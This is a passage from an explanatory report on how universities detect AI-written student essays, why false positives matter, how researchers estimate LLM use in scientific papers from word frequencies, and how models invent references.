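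$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $G$ is how many are green and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each word. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones. A 200-word text with 140 green words has a $z$ of 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

If a student then rewords half of the text, the untouched half has about 70 green words out of 100 and the reworded half about 50. The total of 120 gives a $z$ of 2.8, which chance would produce about once in 350 texts. A university that used such a low threshold would wrongly flag dozens of essays in every 10,000.

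Watermarks work only if the model's maker cooperates. Google DeepMind adds one, SynthID-Text, to the output of its Gemini chatbot, but a student can use a different model. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI has held back its own tools, saying it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers.

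None of these methods can identify a copied source, because usually there isn't one. Even a watermark shows at most which company's model wrote the words, not who asked for them or whether a rule forbade it. A detector's score can also be ambiguous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, gives three possible meanings for "98% AI-generated": the chance that a model wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks generated.

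### How accurate they are

Early detectors were inaccurate. Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools, including Turnitin and GPTZero, in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*. None reached 80% accuracy, and only five exceeded 70%. The tools mistook AI text for human writing more often than the reverse, and they did worse on paraphrased text. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

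Tests from 2026 produced conflicting results. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* tested Turnitin and another commercial detector, Originality, on 192 texts, including essays by learners of English, generated texts and hybrids of the two. According to the jobs site Academic Jobs, Originality classified 69% of the texts correctly and Turnitin 61%, and Originality recognised almost none of the hybrids. The detectors had to sort texts into three categories, which is harder than choosing between human and AI.

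A much larger test gave far better results. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, news and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. Asking a general-purpose model who wrote a text now works too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted with that question, also caught 97% and flagged one human document. In 2023 a professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce tried much the same thing, asking ChatGPT whether it had written students' work, and threatened to fail the class because of its answers, which were worthless.

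One of the researchers works for Pangram. The collections were public, so the models might have seen some of the texts in training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. One mistake in 9,687 documents is also too few to measure the error rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher.

The researchers also ran a smaller test on 860 documents that distinguished who wrote the prose from who had the ideas. The table shows how often three detectors correctly identified the writer. ProseLens is a trained academic detector, and Claude Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic.

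| Who had the ideas | Who wrote the prose | Pangram 4.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ProseLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| AI | AI | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Human | AI | Not scored | 81% | 48% |

The last row covers students who have a model polish their own drafts, the use on which course rules differ most. The scores are low partly because the test counted a text as AI prose however light the editing. In one collection's lightest version, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram ignores editing below a threshold, so the researchers left it out of that row.

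When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 also identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. This may be harder with history essays, where hundreds of students make similar arguments.

General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts, which partly answers Goldbach's complaint that detectors can't give reasons for flagging a text. But the explanations aren't always reliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as proof that it predated LLMs, yet when the researchers changed all the years in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts barely changed. A panel could find such an explanation persuasive even though it had little to do with the verdict.

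#### Where the false positives are

The near-zero error rates apply to ordinary English prose and to the strictest label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake. Both made very few errors when only the "AI" label counted. When "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results also counted, GPTZero's errors rose about tenfold. Pangram also made many more errors when "mixed" labels counted. A teacher who treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation is therefore relying on a result with a much higher error rate than the company advertises.

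Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive figures because they suspected that some were machine translations. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh and found that one flagged 81.4% of human passages. Another flagged a third of genuine student reports and essays, and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. The study also tested methods that need no training examples, set to flag 1% of human text. They kept to that rate but missed much of the machine text.

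### Tools that rewrite generated text

Companies also sell "humanisers", which reword generated text so that detectors classify it as human. They work because rewording can remove the features that detectors have learned to recognise. In a 2023 study of 20 scientific abstracts paraphrased by GPT-4, the average accuracy of the detector Originality fell from 91.3% to 27.8% after the abstracts were run through a rewriting tool.

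Twenty abstracts are a tiny sample, and detectors have changed a lot since. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) still names humanisers as a source of errors. Desai and colleagues measured their 97% on fully generated text, so it is weak evidence of how detectors perform on an essay that a student has deliberately disguised.

Detection companies have responded by training their software on reworded text, but a detector that reacts to fainter signs of AI will usually flag more human writing as well. In *A brief update*, Mills describes seeing significantly more essays flagged in autumn 2025 and hearing the same from other teachers. She wondered whether Turnitin's attempts to improve its paraphrase detection had produced more false positives. It is also possible that more students were generating their essays, and her classes alone can't show which explanation is right.

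### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89. The same tools were almost always right about essays by American students. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

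We'd expect this from detectors that measure predictability, since language learners tend to use common words. The result is weaker evidence about 2026 detectors. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that it may not apply to current systems, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that the dataset was small. Yet Goldbach cited the 61% figure in November 2026 as evidence that detectors fail. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* has a similar limitation, because it used a detector that OpenAI built in 2019 for a much older model.

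The bias may remain despite the improvement, because an error rate close to zero across thousands of documents could hide a higher rate among a few hundred written by learners of English. A university that wants to use a detector should ask for its error rates on writing by these learners and on the kind of assignment the university sets.

### Why a small error rate can still matter

The share of accused students who are innocent depends on how many of the essays checked were AI-generated, so a 1% false-positive rate does not mean that 1% of the accused are innocent.

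A hypothetical detector screens 10,000 essays, catching 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. These rates are close to those Turnitin has given for its own detector, which it says misses about 15% of AI writing and has a false-positive rate below 1%.

| Generated essays among 10,000 | Generated essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
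| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |

In general, if $g$ is the share of essays that are generated, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong}=\frac{f(1-g)}{f(1-g)+c\,g}$$

The false-positive rate matters most here. At a rate of 0.01%, as in the test by Desai and colleagues, the detector would wrongly flag about one human essay even in the second row, and 99% of flags would be right. The Kazakh detector flagged a third of students' genuine work. At that rate, most flags would be wrong in both rows, even if the detector caught every generated essay.

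Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that Turnitin scored 19.4% of the work it assessed from American students as more than 80% AI-generated, compared with 10.2% in Australia and 9.8% in the UK. The true shares are uncertain because these figures include the detector's mistakes. Some of the students also had permission to use AI, so the share of misconduct is lower than the share of generated text.

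If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's will be flagged repeatedly, while most others will never be flagged. A panel may then read the repeated flags as a pattern of cheating.

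### What a panel can use instead

UK universities generally decide misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rule. In the second row of the table, 65% of flags are right, so a panel that treated a flag alone as meeting this standard would find all 98 wrongly flagged students guilty. Panels also seldom know the figures needed to calculate that percentage. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that opaque scores fit poorly with the standard and that universities will have to rely more on vivas, despite the cost.

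In a viva, the examiner might ask our history student why the essay relies on one newspaper, or what a phrase in the third paragraph means. A student who can't answer probably didn't write the essay. A student who can answer may still have cheated, because someone who studies a generated essay carefully can discuss it well. Nervous students, and those who speak English less well than they write it, may do badly when questioned about their own work. According to Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, many UK universities use vivas mainly to investigate suspected misconduct, so students know from the start that the examiner is suspicious.

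Word processors can save earlier versions of a document, and these draft histories show how it grew. An essay written over four evenings, with deleted sentences and moved paragraphs, looks different from 1,500 words pasted in at once. *Argus*, the system for reviewing programming homework, applies the same idea to code. Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities* considers how accused students can defend themselves. Drafts are more useful to the student than to the university in these cases. A convincing history is good evidence of honest work, although students can type out a generated essay slowly. A missing history proves little, since some people write by hand or paste in their own text from another program.

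A declaration of AI use gives the panel a statement to test. No5 (2026), a set of barristers' chambers, explains that universities adopted declarations because they accepted that many students would use AI to some degree. If a student declares no AI use, showing that the declaration is false still requires proof that they used it. A student who declares more use than the course allows supplies that evidence themselves, so the system may punish honesty more often than lying. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) concludes that declarations may be making things worse.

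An admission ends the dispute over authorship, which makes it attractive to a university with little other evidence. But its reliability depends on how the university obtained it. A student who sees a detector score of 98% and hears that an early admission will bring a lighter penalty may confess to something they didn't do.

Wonkhe's November 2026 review of UK universities' procedures found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, and offer students fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Fairbairn and Sokol (2026), in *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, surveyed experienced lawyers who handle misconduct cases. The lawyers doubted that the procedures were consistent or robust, though they mostly see the cases that went badly.

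### Wrongful accusations

At the University of California, Davis, professors referred two students for misconduct in 2023 after GPTZero and Turnitin flagged their essays, and the university cleared both. At Texas A&M–Commerce, one accused student admitted using ChatGPT and the university exonerated the others.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, published four case summaries in July 2025 about students accused of misconduct with AI. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), the OIA upheld or partly upheld three of the complaints, and three involved international or second-language students. The article calls the cases predictable and not isolated. But four summaries that the OIA chose to publish can't show how often universities make mistakes. A complaint can also be upheld only because the procedure was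 unfair. The OIA reports that it still receives few complaints about AI, although it understands that cases inside universities are increasing. Students who accept a penalty or give up after an internal appeal never reach the OIA.

According to a Washington State University memo quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the boards had no way to tell. This was unfair to the innocent students, who spent weeks under suspicion.

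A detector's flag can also lead to a well-founded case. In October 2026 the provost of Dartmouth College resigned after a detector flagged his writing. Williams (2026), in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*, reports that a faculty committee found he had used AI to alter the writing meaningfully and had not been forthcoming about doing so. The committee's findings, not the score alone, decided the matter.

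### Universities that dropped detectors

Cambridge and other leading British universities declined Turnitin's AI detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled it that August, calculating that, at a 1% error rate, the detector could have falsely flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. Yale has also switched it off, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026, estimating that, at the same 1% rate, the detector had falsely flagged nearly 1,500 of the 150,000 assignments the university checked in one term.

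Three British universities are leaving Turnitin, including its similarity checker. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Southampton and Newcastle objected mainly to what the company might do with students' work, although Turnitin denies training generative models on it. Westminster considered the similarity checker "largely ineffective" against generated work and the AI detector "probabilistic rather than conclusive". Cost also seems to have played a part, so doubts about detection only partly explain the departures.

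Written policies that take a position on detectors mostly reject them too. Ansari collected 55 policy documents, of which 23 take a position. Sixteen reject detectors, five accept them only as an indicator and one requires them. Of the 55, 21 mention oral checks or evidence of the writing process. Individual teachers' practice may differ from policy. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. If a university drops its detector licence, staff may instead paste essays into free websites, which have worse error rates and no agreement about students' data.

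### Should universities keep them for triage?

The argument for keeping detectors is that they can help staff decide whom to talk to. In the 10% example, ten-minute conversations with all 990 flagged students would take 165 hours, and 900 of those students would have handed in generated work. If staff picked 990 students at random, only about 99 would have done so. Interviewing all 10,000 would take over 1,600 hours. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for training and shared institutional rules instead of bans. Mills still uses detection alongside students' records of their process, and may ask to meet a student before giving a grade.

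Teachers who don't use a detector still suspect students of cheating, and their suspicions aren't necessarily fairer. Markers at the University of Reading missed nearly all the GPT-4 exam scripts that researchers secretly submitted. A teacher who relies on instinct may be most suspicious of students who skip class or whose English is suddenly better than expected.

*Harms and ethical risks of AI detection tools in education* (Giray, Caner and Amoozegar, 2026) argues that AI detection is structurally flawed because it weakens fair procedure and does most harm to students who are already disadvantaged. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* adds that detectors often give the same text very different scores on a second run, and that they create distrust in the classroom. Better software may fix the inconsistent scores, but distrust is harder to fix. Triage also assumes that teachers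 can set the score aside once they start talking to the student, but a teacher who has seen "98%" may take ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt. Detectors also mostly catch students who paste in raw output, so those who pay for a good rewriting tool may escape detection.

Using detectors for triage seems defensible where the course restricts AI, the university has checked the error rate on its own students' older essays, and staff ignore "mixed" scores. Essays from before ChatGPT work well for that check because any flag on them is false. The person who conducts the viva shouldn't know the score, and should also interview some students the detector didn't flag. An interview would then no longer amount to an accusation, and the university would learn how much generated work the detector was missing.

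## How much research writing involves a language model

Researchers are generally freer to use LLMs than students are, because journals publish papers mainly for their results, while an essay is partly a test of whether the student can write it. Most journals let authors use a model if they take responsibility for the text and disclose the help. Few authors disclose it, so researchers have had to estimate how common it is from the words in published papers.

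### From grammar correction to ghostwriting

Suppose a biologist in Seoul has finished the experiments and has a rough draft in English. An LLM could correct the grammar, rewrite clumsy paragraphs, translate a section from Korean or write the introduction from a page of notes. The biologist could also upload the data and ask for a complete paper, including an interpretation of the results. That paper would be ghostwritten, meaning that its substance came from someone or something other than its named authors.

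STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from an association of academic publishers, divides these uses into nine kinds, from correcting language, through drafting and translation, to presenting AI-generated content as real data. Significantly rewriting a text counts as drafting, so the biologist's clumsy paragraphs would be in the same category as the generated introduction. STM's 2023 guidelines exempted language correction from disclosure and recommended banning the presentation of AI content as real data. STM leaves the rules for other uses to individual publishers.

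### What journals and conferences require

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the January 2025 AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

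Medical journals often follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to describe any use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. It excludes chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for the work, and warns that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

Publishers' rules on AI differ and keep changing. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* sorts uses by risk. Polishing the language is green, extensive copy editing is amber, and generating conclusions and presenting them as human work is red. Under an earlier version, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, authors did not need to declare copy editing with AI, but now they should. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA stopped allowing AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters to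 the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Among statistics journals, *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) describes one policy that requires authors to report the prompt and the model, while the Annals of Statistics had no specific rule on generative AI when its editor joined the paper's panel.

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 top ones have rules on disclosing AI use. Most of these 35 follow the rules of one of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure must contain. Unsurprisingly, in a survey for Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% of researchers were unclear about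 when to disclose.

### How often authors disclose

He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) and *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) report similar searches in engineering and astronomy. Two other studies used authors' declarations on submission. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers the JAMA Network's 13 journals, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers 49 BMJ Group journals.

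| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| Astronomy papers | 2025 | 0.8% | Saad and Ting |
| JAMA Network submissions | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
| Engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% | Cokyasar |
| BMJ Group submissions | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
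| Papers accepted at EMNLP, a language-processing conference | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

Disclosure rates are low but rising. At the JAMA Network, the rate went from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. JAMA asks every author directly, so its low rate can't be due to authors forgetting to add a statement. Some authors may think that fixing grammar doesn't count, and others may fear that editors will think less of the paper. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) suggests that fear of stigma may explain He and Bu's findings. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, points out that yes-or-no statements don't separate minor language help from more important uses. An author who discloses using a model to fix commas therefore looks the same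 as one who had it write the discussion, which gives the first author a reason not to disclose.

The two conferences show that much higher rates are possible, at least among people who work with these models. But disclosure statements aren't always informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. The detector Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. Nearly all the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought authors rarely needed to disclose. Only about 2% mentioned generating synthetic data, which those researchers rated as the most important use to disclose, though it may simply be much less common.

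### Estimating use from word frequencies

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate". People use these words too, so finding one in a single paper doesn't prove that a model was involved. But a sudden rise in their use across a million papers just after ChatGPT's release is much harder to explain without language models.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, studied 1.19 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. They used 379 marker words that had become unusually common in 2024 and that can appear in a paper on any subject. One of them, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%.

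To turn this into a share of papers, let $q$ be the share that contain the word and $p$ the share that would contain it if nobody used an LLM. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers with LLM assistance, and $r$ the share of those assisted papers that contain the word. Then

$$q=(1-\beta)\,p+\beta\,r$$

and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{q-p}{r-p}\;\ge\;\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

Nobody can observe $r$, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and so gives a minimum. For "these", the minimum is 0.17 divided by 0.67, or 25%. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word, and 17 of those now have it.

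#### Groups of words

The minimum is close to the true share only if nearly every assisted paper contains the word, and no single word is that common. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contain at least one word from a group. For one group of 251 words, the share of full papers rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. If we take 83% as $p$, the minimum is the 12-point rise divided by the remaining 17%, or 71%. The researchers allowed for the trend before ChatGPT and put the minimum at 68%.

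A larger group of words can make the estimate less reliable. If almost every paper already contained one of the words before ChatGPT, $1-p$ is close to zero, and a tiny error in $p$ changes the estimate greatly. The researchers built groups of different sizes, starting with the rarest words, and discarded any group whose standard error exceeded 2.5 percentage points. Their estimate was the highest minimum among the remaining groups.

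Choosing the highest number could easily produce an overestimate, but in simulated data with a known true share, the method came within two percentage points of that share. The simulation took $p$ from simulated papers written before LLMs and included no later drift in human writing, so it tested the arithmetic but not whether the old trend still predicts how people would write today without LLMs.

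### Results for biomedical papers

The estimates rise quickly, and by December 2025 they reach 89% for full papers, with a standard error of 3 points.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion section | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

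Longer texts give a model more opportunities to use a marker word, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random 255-word passages. In December 2025, 32% of passages from Methods sections showed signs of an LLM, compared with 68% from Discussions. Authors may want more help interpreting results than describing their methods. The 32% could also be too low, because Methods sections are more formulaic and may give a model fewer chances to use marker words.

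The differences between countries are even larger. When papers are grouped by the first author's affiliation, the 2025 estimates are 85% for South Korea and 82% for China, but 39% for the United States and 28% for the UK. Some of these are probably underestimates, because the researchers used the same 251 words for every country.

Other fields show the same change in vocabulary. In the abstracts of 1.8 million engineering articles, Cokyasar found 31 marker words 82% more often than their earlier trends predicted. Four control words from the same formal register, including "moreover" and "holistic", fell by 16%, so academic English wasn't simply becoming more formal. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found the strongest effect in computer science and practically none in mathematics. The researchers consider the affected vocabulary, just over a thousand words,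 negligible beside the tens of millions of unique words in the papers. That comparison understates the change, because most of those millions must be names, technical terms and misprints. Of the approximately 14,500 common words they tested, roughly 7% changed.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Estimates for 2024 ranged from 12% to 16%. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, counted papers that used at least two of eight marker words and subtracted the number expected from earlier trends. The difference was around 730,000 papers, or just over 12% of the world's output in 2024.

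This is the simple gap, $q-p$. It can be far below the true share because it misses assisted papers in which the model didn't use the words, and those whose authors would have used them anyway. For the group of 251 words, the gap was only 12 points in 2025, although the estimated share of assisted papers was 68%. Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2024 share at 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers. Kobak had also worked on the best-known earlier estimate, which was "at least 13.5%" of 2024 abstracts, according to *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*. People often read such minimums as the actual share.

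The higher estimates are also closer to survey results. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing.

### Testing the assumptions

#### Longer papers

Saad and Ting tried the same method on astronomy papers and also tested it with neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature", which models would not be expected to favour. With these words the estimate should have been zero, but the method still indicated that 51% of papers in 2025 were LLM-assisted. Astronomy papers had become longer, from a median of about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

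If biomedical papers have also lengthened faster than their earlier trend, the 89% is too high. The 255-word passages avoid this problem because they are all about the same length. The 68% for Discussion passages suggests that at least two-thirds of biomedical papers involved an LLM by the end of 2025, since a paper counts as assisted if any passage in it is. This figure is safer than the 89%, though it still depends on the trend before ChatGPT.

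#### The astronomy estimate

Saad and Ting instead measured how often 38 marker words occurred relative to each paper's length. To learn how often the words occur in assisted writing, they used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. They estimated that 20% of astronomy papers were assisted in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

The 2026 figure has a 95% interval from 77% to 95%, but this covers only statistical error. A bigger uncertainty is how often astronomers would use marker words today if LLMs didn't exist. Saad and Ting assumed that the slow rise before 2020 had continued. Other assumptions about this raised the 2025 estimate to as much as 80%, and the lowest result from any version of their analysis was 36%. They also assumed that marker words are as common in papers that disclose LLM use as in assisted papers that don't. If the words are twice as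 common in papers that disclose it, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points. Even so, only a large error would bring the 2026 share below half.

#### Borrowed and avoided words

All these methods treat unexpected marker words as a sign of LLM use. But people who read a lot of model-written prose may start using the words themselves, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened in speech. A researcher who picked up "underscore" from other people's papers would count as an LLM user, which would make the estimates too high.

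Authors also avoid words that have become known as signs of LLM use, which makes the estimates too low. Use of "delve" fell after mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted astronomy papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Their model allows for this decline, while methods that assume a constant ratio would wrongly show a fall in LLM use.

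Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they think both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by LLMs. The way marker words cluster supports this view. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 of these words. Nearly half of the 2024 papers that used any of them also used "underscore", compared with 3% to 14% in 2022. Someone who absorbs vocabulary from reading would probably pick up a word here and there, whereas an LLM uses many of its typical words together. This evidence isn't conclusive, and Kousha and Thelwall say they can't distinguish generated text, edited text and a style that authors have adopted. The problem will also get worse each year, as the estimates move further from the last period when researchers could observe writing without LLMs.

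### Writing in a second language

The strongest argument for allowing LLMs in research writing is that most of the world's scientists have to publish in a language they didn't grow up with. In Holzwarth and colleagues' data, 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers showed signs of an LLM, compared with 37% from countries where most are. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers containing at least one of the marker words, many of which are uncommon vocabulary, rose from 79% to 95% in the first group and from 92% to 96% in the second. If reviewers used to mark down good research because of awkward English, authors in the first group should now get fairer reviews.

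This levelling has drawbacks. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) notes that models steer non-native writers towards American English, because the models' training text is mostly American. Disclosure rules also affect these writers more. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that declaring translation help may reveal to a biased reviewer that English isn't the researcher's first language. They suggest hiding such statements during review, which seems sensible because reviewers don't need to know who corrected the grammar.

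The argument justifies polishing and translation, such as polishing the biologist's rough English draft, but not asking a model what the results mean. It also can't explain all the use of language models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the biomedical method to abstracts written in Korean and estimated that 41.9% were LLM-assisted in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026. Most of the researchers were presumably writing in their first language, although some may have had a model translate an English draft.

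### Why this is not a misconduct rate

None of these estimates measures how many researchers broke a rule. A paper in which a model rewrote one paragraph counts the same as one it wrote entirely. He and Bu say their method can't distinguish polishing, which journals usually permit, from generating text in ways that may break the rules.

Surveys suggest that researchers use LLMs more often for editing than for drafting. Among 816 researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2024, 50% had used an LLM to fix grammar or rephrase text and 21% to draft paragraphs from their ideas. A *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024 found that 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Both surveys are now old, and people may be more willing to admit to editing than to drafting. The Korean study suggests heavier use, since it found that light polishing alone couldn't have produced the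 vocabulary in the abstracts, though it tested only one prompt and one model.

Detectors give a lower figure because they measure something narrower. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used the detector Originality to flag articles in JAMA Network Open that it judged to contain more than 10% AI-generated text. It flagged 11.3% of the articles published in March 2025, compared with 0% to 2.2% in each month before LLMs were popular. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed LLM help with writing, so it probably misses a lot of light editing. A flagged article may break no rule except the one requiring authors to disclose LLM use.

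Many authors have probably broken journals' disclosure rules. He and Bu estimated that, in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, and most of the journals they studied required disclosure. But some publishers exempted copy editing at the time, so a missing statement isn't always a breach. Even when it is, failing to mention a grammar check is a much smaller offence than putting one's name on a paper that a model wrote.

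Saad and Ting argue that authors are mostly avoiding stigma, not concealing misconduct, because almost every disclosure they read mentions only grammar, clarity or language editing. This is probably true of most authors, but the disclosures are weak evidence, since someone whose whole paper came from a model is the least likely to say so. Marker words are also inconclusive, because a researcher can take the hypothesis, analysis and conclusions from a model, write every sentence personally, and produce a paper that looks unassisted. Invented references are better evidence of carelessness or fraud, because they show that nobody checked the text.

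## Invented references, paper mills and mass-produced papers

A reference in a scientific paper follows a strict pattern of authors, title, journal, year and page numbers, so an LLM can easily write a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. When someone asks for a source on sleep and memory, the model picks likely words, as it does in any other sentence, without checking that the paper exists. It might combine the surnames of sleep researchers, a title in the usual style and a journal that publishes such work. Many chatbots can now search the web first, but a model can still garble what it finds. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied.

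Many invented references are partly real. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, describe one that combines the title, conference and DOI (a permanent code that links to a publication) of a real paper with the names of three prominent researchers who didn't write it. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found two references that changed a real paper's title and authors but kept its correct identifier. A reader who looked up the identifier would find a real paper and might not notice the differences.

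An invented reference is the clearest trace of unchecked LLM text, because readers can check whether a cited work exists. Word choice is weaker evidence, since an author may just like the word "underscore". However, an author can copy an invented reference without using an LLM. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers cite them. A paper written entirely by a model may also cite only real works. Those works may not support the claims attached to them, which is much harder to check.

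### Carelessness or fraud

Suppose the biologist in Seoul asks a model to add references to the introduction and submits the paper without looking them up. Two of the forty references don't exist. The biologist was careless and broke the usual rule that authors answer for the whole text, but the experiments took place and the results may be right. If someone else asks a model for an entire paper, including the measurements, that paper is entirely fraudulent, but its reference list could look the same.

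In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) list paper mills, intentional misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes of invented references, but their audit can't distinguish between them. The number of invented references in a paper helps a little in distinguishing these causes. A press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works, mentions an article in which 18 of the 30 references were fake, which is hard to explain as an oversight.

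Denny and colleagues cite Resnik and Hosseini's argument that invented references may amount to research misconduct when citations serve as data. For example, in a review that pools the results of earlier studies, an invented study would add false evidence.

### Counting references that don't exist

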